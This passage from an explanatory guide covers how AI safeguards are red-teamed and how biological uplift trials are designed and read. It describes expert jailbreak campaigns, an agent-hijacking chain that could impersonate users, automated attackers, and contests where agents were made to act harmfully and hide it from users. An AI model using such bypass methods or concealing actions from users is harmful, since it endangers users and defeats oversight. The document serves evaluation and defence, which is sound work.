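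A retest therefore has to go beyond replaying the original attack. Tern's retest might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Check | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original jailbreak, 20 original requests | 9 useful answers | 0 |
| Same method in new words, 20 original requests | 8 useful answers | 6 |
| Same method in new words, ten secret requests | 4 useful answers | 3 |
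| 100 harmless security questions | 2 blocked | 9 blocked |

Larkfield's fix mostly recognises the reported wording, and its customers now get more false alarms. If Tern had run only the first check, Larkfield could have announced a complete repair. Tern should also spend a day or two looking for entirely new attacks.

The retest needs its own time in the schedule. After AISI reported its jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI says its launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks from its other outside testing campaigns. That is good evidence that OpenAI dealt with those attacks, but much weaker evidence that AISI's experts could not have found another jailbreak in six more hours.

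### Small expert teams

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the two best-documented expert engagements, which OpenAI held with government institutes that year. In May AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

OpenAI gave AISI helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and prototypes of the safeguards. AISI could also read the reasoning of the AI systems that monitor conversations. OpenAI turned off account bans. When AISI wanted to study one part of the system, OpenAI also turned off some of the other protections. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again.

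AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, using both manual and automated attacks. Some exposed weak points in the classifiers, which OpenAI then retrained. Others described product configurations that let people send or extract malicious material without triggering moderation. A team that tested only the model's answers would have missed these configuration problems.

By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags during development. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This conclusion depends on the monitors continuing to work and the attacker having no fresh accounts.

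CAISI, the American institute, examined the security of ChatGPT Agent. Its team found two new software vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined the vulnerabilities with a method of hijacking the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

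If CAISI had stopped when the vulnerabilities looked harmless, it would have reported that the product was much safer than it was. It succeeded by combining knowledge of ordinary software security and AI, and that combination is the main reason to pay for a team of specialists.

These details come from OpenAI, which had reason to emphasise that problems were found and fixed. NIST (CAISI's parent agency) and the UK AI Security Institute publicised the work and referred readers to the companies' posts. NIST confirmed that the testing had led to concrete security improvements.

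### Automated attack generation

An automated attacker is a model or program that writes attacks, observes the results and tries again. It can make far more attempts than a human team. In July 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in its other models, particularly vulnerability to prompt injection. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) explains that GPT-Red sends a prompt, reads the response and adjusts its next attempt, dropping attacks that fail and developing those that work.

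OpenAI trained GPT-Red through self-play, in which an attacking model improves by competing against models learning to defend themselves. It then used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more robust. According to the technical paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), the attacker has so far had less training on long conversations, on images and other media, and on jailbreaks that get models to break content rules. GPT-Red would therefore be a poor choice as the only test of safeguards against biological misuse.

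Automated attackers also tend to produce a narrow range of attacks. OpenAI wrote that earlier systems often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. An automated attacker that finds nothing after a million attempts may have tried a million versions of the same few ideas. Its failure is even weaker evidence that the model is robust if the developer trained the model against that attacker, since the model has already learned to resist it. Outside assessors can help by bringing an attacker the developer hasn't used.

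People and software often work better together. For GPT-5.5, AISI's experts found a way past the safeguards, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness (the software through which the model carries out a task) that applied the method throughout long conversations. This made the jailbreak more powerful than it would have been if a person had typed the same messages.

### Open competitions

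Gray Swan's agent contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated situations, such as a medical assistant that should keep patients' records private. The organisers hid the models' names and added new targets each week. They offered $171,800 in prizes for the number of successes, speed, and being first to break a target.

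Contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to less than $3 per successful attempt, not counting the platform, the judges and the computing power. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind of forbidden behaviour. Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct attacks.

Automated judges marked the entries, and experts from the British and American institutes settled appeals. Appeals are better at correcting wrongly rejected attacks than wrongly accepted ones, because contestants have no reason to appeal a mistake in their favor. When Gray Swan and AISI built a benchmark from the contest, they put the successful attacks through a stricter automated judge and kept 4,700.

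Attacks that worked on the most robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. A contest can therefore produce attacks that work on models it didn't include. The benchmark attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, neither of which was in the contest.

Gray Swan now runs its competitions regularly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Contestants had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user, who might see only the agent's final message. Gray Swan gives each developer the attacks on its own models, and AISI and CAISI the full data.

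*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of this competition between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty on prompt injection as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge yet. Reflection is one of the sponsors, and organisers of these events have made similar claims before.

Competitions are good at finding varied attacks cheaply, but they suit some dangers better than others. Although organisers can invite the public to make a simulated shopping agent break its rules, they can't safely publish detailed biological questions and a guide to the correct answers.

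### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays only for success and can stay open for months. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one for universal jailbreaks in biology and choose who may take part.

| | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top prize | $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |
| Target | The classifiers protecting its latest and most advanced model | GPT-5.6, and GPT-5.5 until 27 July |
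| Test | A private set of harmful biological questions | A fixed biological safety challenge |
| Smaller awards | A sliding scale for detailed and accurate answers | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Entry | By application, through HackerOne | By application, with an existing ChatGPT account |
| Secrecy | Nondisclosure agreement | Nondisclosure agreement |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives accepted participants free access to a copy of the live model and its classifiers. They can say publicly they are taking part, but they can't disclose the questions, what they learn about the safeguards, or which models they tested. Anthropic can indefinitely keep, share and publish everything they submit. It alone decides whether an answer contains enough harmful information to earn a prize.

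OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the full $25,000 prize only to the first person to get answers to all five questions with a single prompt, starting from a fresh conversation and without triggering moderation. OpenAI (2026) doubled the prize in July and made the programme permanent.

Anthropic has also raised its prizes, from up to $15,000 in its first bounty for universal jailbreaks to up to $25,000 in a later one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Rising prizes may mean that jailbreaks are getting harder to find, or only that developers want more people to look for them.

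A bounty that nobody wins is hard to interpret, because people who doubt they can win may not try very hard. MSPowerUser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore* quotes Anthropic's estimate that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months on an early bounty, an average of about 16 hours each. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether an unclaimed prize reflects thousands of hours of skilled work or little effort.

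### Public red-teaming events

Participants in public events look for faults that ordinary users might encounter. In 2024, Humane Intelligence ran a contest with NIST to test office software for tasks such as programming and automating routine work. It was open to people who couldn't write code.

Axios reports that entrants in the online round worked through set scenarios and tried to find as many "violative outcomes" as possible. Its article appeared while the contest was still recruiting, so it gives no findings. The description suggests that the round rewarded the number of faults found. This scoring encourages broad searching, but an entrant might score higher by reporting ten trivial errors than by spending the day on one serious leak of personal data. Organisers can avoid this by giving more points for severe faults and none for duplicates.

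People from varied backgrounds may notice a biased or false answer that a security expert would overlook. But if a few hundred members of the public fail to get instructions for a weapon, that is very little evidence of what a trained attacker could do.

### Choosing a format

| Format | Main costs | Coverage | What it means if nobody finds a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small expert team | Specialists' time and the developer's staff time | Deep, but limited to a few dangers | These experts failed with this access and this many hours |
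| Automated attacks | Computing power and building the attacker | Huge numbers of attempts, often on similar lines | This attacker failed; a different one might not |
| Open competition | Prizes, a platform and judges | Many people, models and methods | Encouraging if many skilled people tried that particular target |
| Bug bounty | Prizes for successes, and staff to check reports | Continuous but unpredictable | Very little unless the developer discloses how many people tried and for how long |
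| Public event | Recruitment, venue and support | Everyday faults in ordinary use | Very little about skilled attackers |

A developer about to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge should start with an expert team. A bounty can then keep people looking for new jailbreak methods, and an automated attacker can check every update. A company releasing an office assistant might get more from a competition or a public event.

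### What the numbers mean

An attack success rate depends heavily on what the assessor counts. In Gray Swan's 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The contest paper gives an average of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and a session can presumably include several attempts. The rate was 100% if we count forbidden behaviours, because contestants got every model to commit all of them. All three figures are correct, so a developer could report the one it prefers.

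A finding of "no universal jailbreak" also needs a definition of "universal", because the threshold varies. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty required answers to all five questions, whereas Tern's contract requires 15 out of 20. In Gray Swan's contest, one reusable attack worked on 58% of the behaviours for Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, which would count as universal under some definitions but not others.

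The length of the search also matters. On 30 June 2026 Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. But it had released the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, which gave the public only about three days to look for one.

The number of expert hours needed for a first successful jailbreak, such as AISI's six hours on GPT-5.5, is easier to understand than a percentage, but it depends on who the experts were and what help they had. An attacker without access to the developer's internal rules would usually need longer.

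Simple probability can show how much a run of failures proves. Suppose every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If 300 attempts fail, we can ask how large *p* could be before such bad luck became implausible, using 5% as the cut-off:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The true rate could therefore still be about 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. Dividing three by the number of attempts is a quick way to get this figure.

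A rate well below 1% can still be dangerous. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If each jailbreak attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts will probably succeed at least once. An assessor who makes 300 attempts on the same model would see no successes about 22% of the time. The assessor would need about 600 attempts, all unsuccessful, to rule out a success rate above 0.5% with 95% confidence.

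These sums work reasonably well when someone repeats a fixed attack and the model's answers vary by chance. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, for example, worked about half the time, so three separate tries would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The sums work badly when an attacker uses each refusal to improve the next attempt, as skilled testers and GPT-Red do, because the chance of success can then rise sharply. AISI's experts spent six hours developing their jailbreak of GPT-5.5, and it then worked on every request, so an average over all their attempts would not describe either the search or the finished attack.

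Repeated attempts can also make testing look more thorough than it was. Suppose a tester fails 300 times, using ten methods with 30 slightly different wordings each. If all the wordings of a method succeed or fail together, the tester has made only ten independent attempts, and up to about 26% of new methods might still work. Assessors should therefore record the number of distinct methods they tried as well as the number of attempts.

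OpenAI suggests that assessors also consider the expected cost of a success when they can measure repeated attempts. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker needs 200 attempts on average. If each attempt costs $2 in computing power and replacement accounts, a success costs about $400, which is cheap for a criminal who expects to make thousands from a ransomware attack. Account bans help the defender, because an attacker who loses an account every 20 attempts may never reach 200.

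## Designing an uplift study

A jailbreak can get dangerous answers out of a model, but the person who receives them may not be able to use them. An uplift study tests whether people can use such answers. The strongest version is a randomised controlled trial, which gives the model to a randomly chosen group of participants and not to the rest, so the two groups should otherwise be alike.

Leading organisations' definitions of "uplift" contradict one another, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out. RAND counts any improvement in human performance, while the UK's AISI means help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the word for the change in a model's own scores between versions. That comparison involves no human participants, so it can't show whether people do better.

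### Turning a worry into a question

To make the question "Could this model help a novice make a weapon?" specific enough to test, the designers have to decide who counts as a novice, which part of the work to study, and what help the novice would have without the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thoroughly documented uplift study. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 participants. It tested whether people with almost no laboratory experience, working alone for eight weeks, would complete more of the practical work involved in making a virus with AI and the internet than with the internet alone. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site calls it the largest and longest in-person trial of AI in biology.

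The question left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. It also covered only one route to one kind of weapon. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One of them stressed that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

### Participants and the comparison group

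Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they look for people who resemble the imagined attacker in the ways that matter most. Active Site accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Of these participants, 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological sciences. Many knew far more biology than a typical member of the public, even though they were novices in the lab.

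Convenient participants can be poor stand-ins for attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that AI companies' own employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know too much about the subject. It suggests recording participants' education, scientific background and experience with AI so that readers can judge whom the results apply to.

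Studies of experts are harder to run than studies of novices. One organiser of the Active Site trial reports that teams of experts are difficult to recruit and that success is hard to define when the task is original research (METR, 2026). A grader can check the product when a novice follows an established procedure, but nobody knows in advance what a good result looks like when experts are trying to design something new. The experts' work may also be dangerous enough to need closer oversight.

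Most studies so far have tested people individually. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that researchers also need to understand uplift in groups, since some of the attackers they worry about would work together.

The comparison group can usually use the internet but not AI. This has become hard to arrange because search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. Active Site blocked these answers, along with every AI tool it knew of, on the laptops it issued and on its network. Control participants could read discussion forums but not post questions, and they couldn't use email or messaging. Anthropic has described its control condition as "2023 level" online resources, but today's internet contains a lot of AI-written material that didn't exist then.

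Comparing the new model's users with an internet-only group shows what AI as a whole adds. A developer deciding whether to release a new model may care more about what it adds to the models people already have, in which case the comparison group should have those models. But if each of five successive models adds three percentage points to the last one's success rate, every release looks harmless in this comparison, even though together they have added 15 points. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem. The best design has three groups (internet only, existing models and the new model), but it needs more participants.

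### Harmless tasks

Researchers can't ethically ask students to make a dangerous virus, so they choose harmless tasks that call for similar skills. Active Site used five, ranging from measuring liquids accurately to producing a harmless virus. It deliberately chose materials that didn't carry over from one task to the next, so nobody assembled a complete working process. This also meant the trial couldn't show whether participants could have joined the steps together.

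Designers also decide how much to tell participants. If they provide full instructions, they mostly test whether AI helps people carry out the hands-on work. Active Site gave participants only the goal of each task and a list of available supplies, some irrelevant, so they had to work out the method as well. Allowing several methods is more realistic but requires stocking equipment for each one.

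A pilot with a few people can reveal tasks that are impossible, trivial or badly worded. One practitioner suggested also running AI agents through the tasks as mock participants. This is cheap and may expose loopholes, but agents are poor substitutes for people, who make physical mistakes such as spilling things.

### The model, the training and the time allowed

To estimate the worst case, a study should give participants the model with its safeguards reduced. Active Site's participants used models without safety classifiers. A study of the product as customers will use it should leave the safeguards on.

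The model should also stay the same throughout the study. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends "pinning" the version, or arranging with the developer that it won't change during the trial. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun to refuse more requests while the team was still designing its experiment, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. In a three-month study, people who started late could be using a different version from those who started early, even if the model's name hadn't changed.

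Active Site let participants choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This is realistic, and it lets people ask one model to check another's work. But the result can't be attributed to any one model, so a developer that needs evidence about its own model would have to restrict participants to it.

Participants also need to know how to use AI. Active Site gave everyone four hours of general training before assigning them to groups. If only the AI group had been trained, its members might have picked up some biology from the exercises, and the researchers would have wrongly attributed the effect of that training to the model.

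How much training participants should get in using AI depends on whether the study is about current or future users. Someone new to AI may get little from it in the first week and a great deal six months later. For a worst-case estimate, most of the practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought participants should be trained or already experienced.

The time allowed has a similar effect. Active Site's participants had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, which gave them time to fail, learn and try again. In a computer-based study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Shorter studies fit a release schedule better but provide less evidence about whether someone could acquire a skill.

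Attackers may be highly motivated, so participants need a reason to persist. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests bonuses for reaching milestones, but a bonus also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

### Grading and fixing the outcome in advance

Graders who know a participant's group may unintentionally favour one side. Active Site labelled participants' samples with codes, and two couriers who took no part in grading or analysis collected the samples. Staff mixed samples from both groups before assessing them. If grading depends on judgement, at least two people should mark each item independently, and the report should include how often they agreed.

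Participants always know whether they have AI. Some people in the control group may feel disadvantaged and try less hard, while some in the AI group may trust the model too much. Researchers can't remove these effects, and some would argue that they shouldn't try, because an attacker's confidence in AI is part of how AI helps.

The researchers should also pre-register the study by writing down the main outcome they will measure, and how they will analyse it, before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could try a dozen measures and report the one that looks best. Active Site registered its main outcome, completion of three core tasks, before participants began.

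A study's plan can still change after the trial. Active Site cut the pass mark for one task to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach it. It did this before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, so the change couldn't have been a way of favouring either group. A change made after the analysts knew would be much more suspect.

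Active Site also tested four secondary outcomes without adjusting for their number, on the grounds that each measured a distinct skill. If the outcomes were independent and AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

One positive result among the four would therefore be weaker evidence than the same result on the main outcome.

Expert forecasts collected in advance make it possible to tell afterwards whether the result was a surprise. According to METR's account, this made the Active Site trial more useful to decision-makers. The developer should also state in advance which result would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, because once it has seen the results it can always find a reason to treat them as too low to act on.

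### Ethics, biosafety and hazardous results

An ethics board reviews the risks to participants, their pay and their freedom to leave, while a biosafety committee reviews the materials and the laboratory. Active Site had both reviews, and its participants took safety training before starting. Someone still has to watch novices while they work, to keep them safe and record what they do.

The results can be hazardous too. A table showing where novices fail, and which AI advice got them through, would help an attacker. The transcripts may be more dangerous, particularly if the model had no safeguards. Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide who may read the transcripts, where to store them, who to tell first about an alarming result, and who can approve publication.

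Active Site gave the last job to an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security. The board included one representative from each of two funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention. The Forum's members are AI developers with an interest in the result, so the board would have been more independent without the Forum's representative. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design.

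Secrecy often goes further than safety requires. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, three were never expected to be published, for security or commercial reasons. One interviewee complained that system cards may omit even whether participants had a day or a week, though this detail would be of little use to anyone trying to build a weapon. It would be better to publish the design and the main numbers, and give the sensitive details to a government institute.

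### Measuring the uplift

Let *p*₁ be the share of people who succeed without the model and *p*₂ the share who succeed with it. There are three common measures:

- Difference in success rates = *p*₂ − *p*₁
- Ratio of success rates = *p*₂ ÷ *p*₁
- Difference in mean score = average score with the model − average score without it

The difference and the ratio can give opposite impressions of the same data. The table shows two invented studies with 100 people in each group.

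| Task | Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 2 | 6 | 4 percentage points | 3 |
| Moderate | 40 | 60 | 20 percentage points | 1.5 |

A journalist could accurately report that AI triples novices' chances of success on the very hard task, or that 94% of them still fail. If 1,000 people attempted each task, AI would produce about 40 extra successes on the very hard one and 200 on the moderate one. Which increase matters more depends on what success enables people to do. An extra 40 people able to cause a pandemic would be a catastrophe, unlike an extra 200 able to grow ordinary cells.

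The hard task's result is also very uncertain. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −1 to 9 percentage points for the difference and from 0.6 to 14.5 for the ratio, so the data are compatible with the model being anything from slightly unhelpful to enormously helpful. If nobody in the control group had succeeded, the ratio would be undefined.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, reports its result as a ratio, with novices using AI 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. That ratio could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%, and a policymaker would react very differently to the two. Reports should give both groups' success rates so that readers can calculate the ratio or any other comparison themselves.

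Mean scores capture partial progress, which matters when few people finish the task. Hong and colleagues broke each task into steps and recorded how far each participant got. But a ten-point gain on a marking scheme could come entirely from easy early steps, so the score needs to reflect which steps would stop an attacker.

### Working out how many people to recruit

A trial with too few people will probably miss a real effect. Researchers usually ask for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if it exists. They combine this with a two-sided 5% test, which looks for harm as well as help and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is neither. The approximate number needed in each group is:

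*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the two-sided 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.10² = 196

To detect a rise from 5% to 10%:

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 431

The table uses a slightly fuller version of the formula, which assumes a common success rate when calculating the false-alarm threshold and gives 199 and 435.

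| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 20% | 76 |
| 10% | 20% | 199 |
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 50% | 60% | 388 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many participants, provided the success rates stay similar. The first and third rows both show the success rate doubling, but the row with the lower rates requires more than twice as many participants. Both patterns are a problem for research on weapons, where the tasks are meant to be hard and even a small increase in success may matter.

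Active Site planned for about 75 people per group, using a one-sided 5% test (which looks only for improvement) and 90% power. Based on pilot work, it expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer did, and there was no significant difference between the groups. Given the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a rise from roughly 7% to 12%). The result is good evidence against a very large effect but does not rule out a modest one.

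The median sample across the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed was 110 people, or 55 per group if split equally. If 10% of participants succeeded without AI, a study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if about 31% or more succeeded with AI.

*Principles and Guidelines* sets a false-alarm rate of 0.5% for novel causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. At that rate, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes about 333 people per group. This standard is sensible for a surprising scientific claim, but I would be reluctant to have a developer apply it to a safety decision, because a stricter test is more likely to miss a real danger.

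Scores need fewer people than pass marks. To detect a difference of *d* standard deviations (the standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores vary), the formula is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation in average scores takes about 63 people per group. A sensible design might therefore use a score to test whether AI helps at all, and also report the pass rate and how uncertain it is.

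### Cheaper substitutes

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took four people more than a year. At that rate, a trial with 435 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million, although the true figure would be lower because some costs don't grow with the number of participants. Developers usually want an answer sooner and for less money.

| Substitute | What it measures | What it leaves out |
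|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark, such as SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test | Whether the model can answer specialists' questions | Whether a novice would ask the right question, spot a wrong answer or be able to act on a correct one |
| Expert probing | Specialists' opinions of how useful the model would be | What novices actually do with it |
| Planning on paper | Whether people write better plans with AI | Whether they could carry the plans out |
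| Computer-based tasks | How well people solve technical problems with AI | Manual skill, equipment and failed experiments |
| Partial laboratory tasks | Practical performance on selected steps | Obtaining materials and joining the steps together |

A benchmark isn't always much cheaper than a trial. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million, but that LAB-Bench, another leading biology benchmark, cost $2.9 million, more than the whole Active Site trial. A developer can rerun a benchmark on every new model, which it can't do with a trial. But models soon outscore the experts. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, and after that a high score could no longer help to rule anything out.

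Planning on paper has the weakest reputation, and many of the practitioners consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* found it highly dubious as a stand-in for a realistic attack. A convincing plan can still fail at the first step that depends on manual skill or timing. Partial laboratory tasks are much better, and Active Site's trial was essentially a long series of them.

The substitutes are most useful in sequence. If a model does badly on a benchmark after serious elicitation, it probably can't teach a novice much, and a trial would waste money. If it does well, experts can probe it to identify the steps where help would matter most, and a small laboratory study can test those steps before anyone pays for a full trial.

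### What can go wrong in a full trial

Control participants can cheat more easily than patients in a drug trial, because nearly everyone has a chatbot at home. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, and a fifth of the control group secretly use it and get the full benefit. The control group's rate rises to 12%, the measured difference shrinks from ten percentage points to eight, and the researchers need about 330 people per group instead of 200 to detect it.

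In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since people don't always admit to it. Practitioners recommend issuing locked-down computers, keeping the groups apart, and offering an amnesty at the end so that participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Shared equipment can also contaminate results, because one person's mistake can ruin the next person's sample.

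Dropout distorts the results most when it differs between the groups. If struggling participants gave up in the AI group but carried on in the other, the remaining AI users would look better than they should. In Active Site's study, dropout was nearly equal, with 12 people in the internet group and 13 in the AI group leaving early or missing too many sessions. The main analysis kept all 25 and counted them as failures. This preserves the comparison between randomly assigned groups but lowers both success rates. If 16% of each group drop out and count as failures, a rise from 10% to 20% becomes a rise from 8.4% to 16.8%, and the trial needs about 240 people per group to detect it.

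An uplift study can underestimate a model if participants prompt it poorly. Four in ten people in Active Site's AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. Zhang found that models working alone often outperformed novices using them, so the novices evidently weren't getting all they could from the models. But Active Site's heavier AI users did no better on the one task that Hong and colleagues could check, which suggests that simply encouraging people to use AI more wouldn't have changed much.

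An uplift trial measures the model and its users together. This is appropriate for finding out what novices can do now, but the result may underestimate what they could do after a year's practice, or with software built by others to make the model easier to use.

The models also change faster than researchers can publish. According to METR, four new frontier models launched while the Active Site trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, 15 days before the trial ended, so the results mostly describe older models. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, developers had released even newer models.

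Giving participants each new model as it comes out keeps a trial realistic but makes it harder to tell which model the results apply to. Using one model throughout avoids this problem, though that model may be obsolete by the time the results are ready. METR's account proposes that developers keep using quicker tests for each release, with large trials about twice a year to check whether those tests still predict what people can do. This approach depends on developers being able to tighten safeguards after a worrying result. They can't do that once they have released a model's weights, so the developer of an open-weight model needs the evidence before release.

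## What uplift studies have found

Published estimates of biological uplift range from no measurable benefit to a fourfold improvement. Much of the spread comes from the age of the models and from whether participants worked at a computer or a laboratory bench. METR has used the same method to measure how AI affects programmers' speed, and its results changed direction within a year.

### Early studies of attack planning

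*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports RAND's test of chatbots from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, each in one of four invented scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write a plan. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four judging the biology and four the operation.

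RAND combined the scores for operations and biology by multiplying them and taking the square root, because an attack needs both parts to work. One team scored 4.50 for its operation but only 1.25 for its biology, which gives a combined score of 2.4, compared with about 2.9 for an ordinary average.

Teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval for the chatbots' effect that runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A large benefit from those chatbots is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. None of the plans was good enough for an effective attack.

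The make-up of the team seemed to matter more than the chatbot. RAND added three teams with chatbots to one scenario. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at jailbreaking, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. But Mouton and colleagues attribute its biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The judges also did not formally discuss its plan, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

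RAND tested models with their safeguards on, and one of the two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. RAND's result is therefore weak evidence about what someone could do with a helpful-only model.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of GPT-4. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, whose biosecurity specialists wrote the tasks and graded the answers. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet. All participants had up to five hours to complete five written tasks, which covered the stages of an attack from the initial idea to the release.

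GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version, so the difference doesn't show that experts benefit more. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'.

OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant under a stricter test that allowed for so many comparisons. According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested nothing else. Readers can reasonably give that difference some weight, since OpenAI argues that missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm. With only 25 people in each group, the study could reliably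 detect only very large effects.

OpenAI also found that people could easily find dangerous biological information without GPT-4. Yet biological attacks are rare, which suggests that information is not the main obstacle. Neither RAND nor OpenAI tested whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work.

### Anthropic's weapons-planning trial

Anthropic used a planning trial to help decide how to protect Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The contractors SepalAI and Mercor supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven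 developers and listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic.

An online primer, *Claude 4*, summarises the results from Anthropic's system card. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each give or take 13 percentage points. The Opus 4 group therefore scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. For Sonnet 4 the ratio was 1.70. Anthropic had set 2.8 as the ratio that would require stronger safeguards, and it judged 2.53 close enough that it couldn't rule out needing them.

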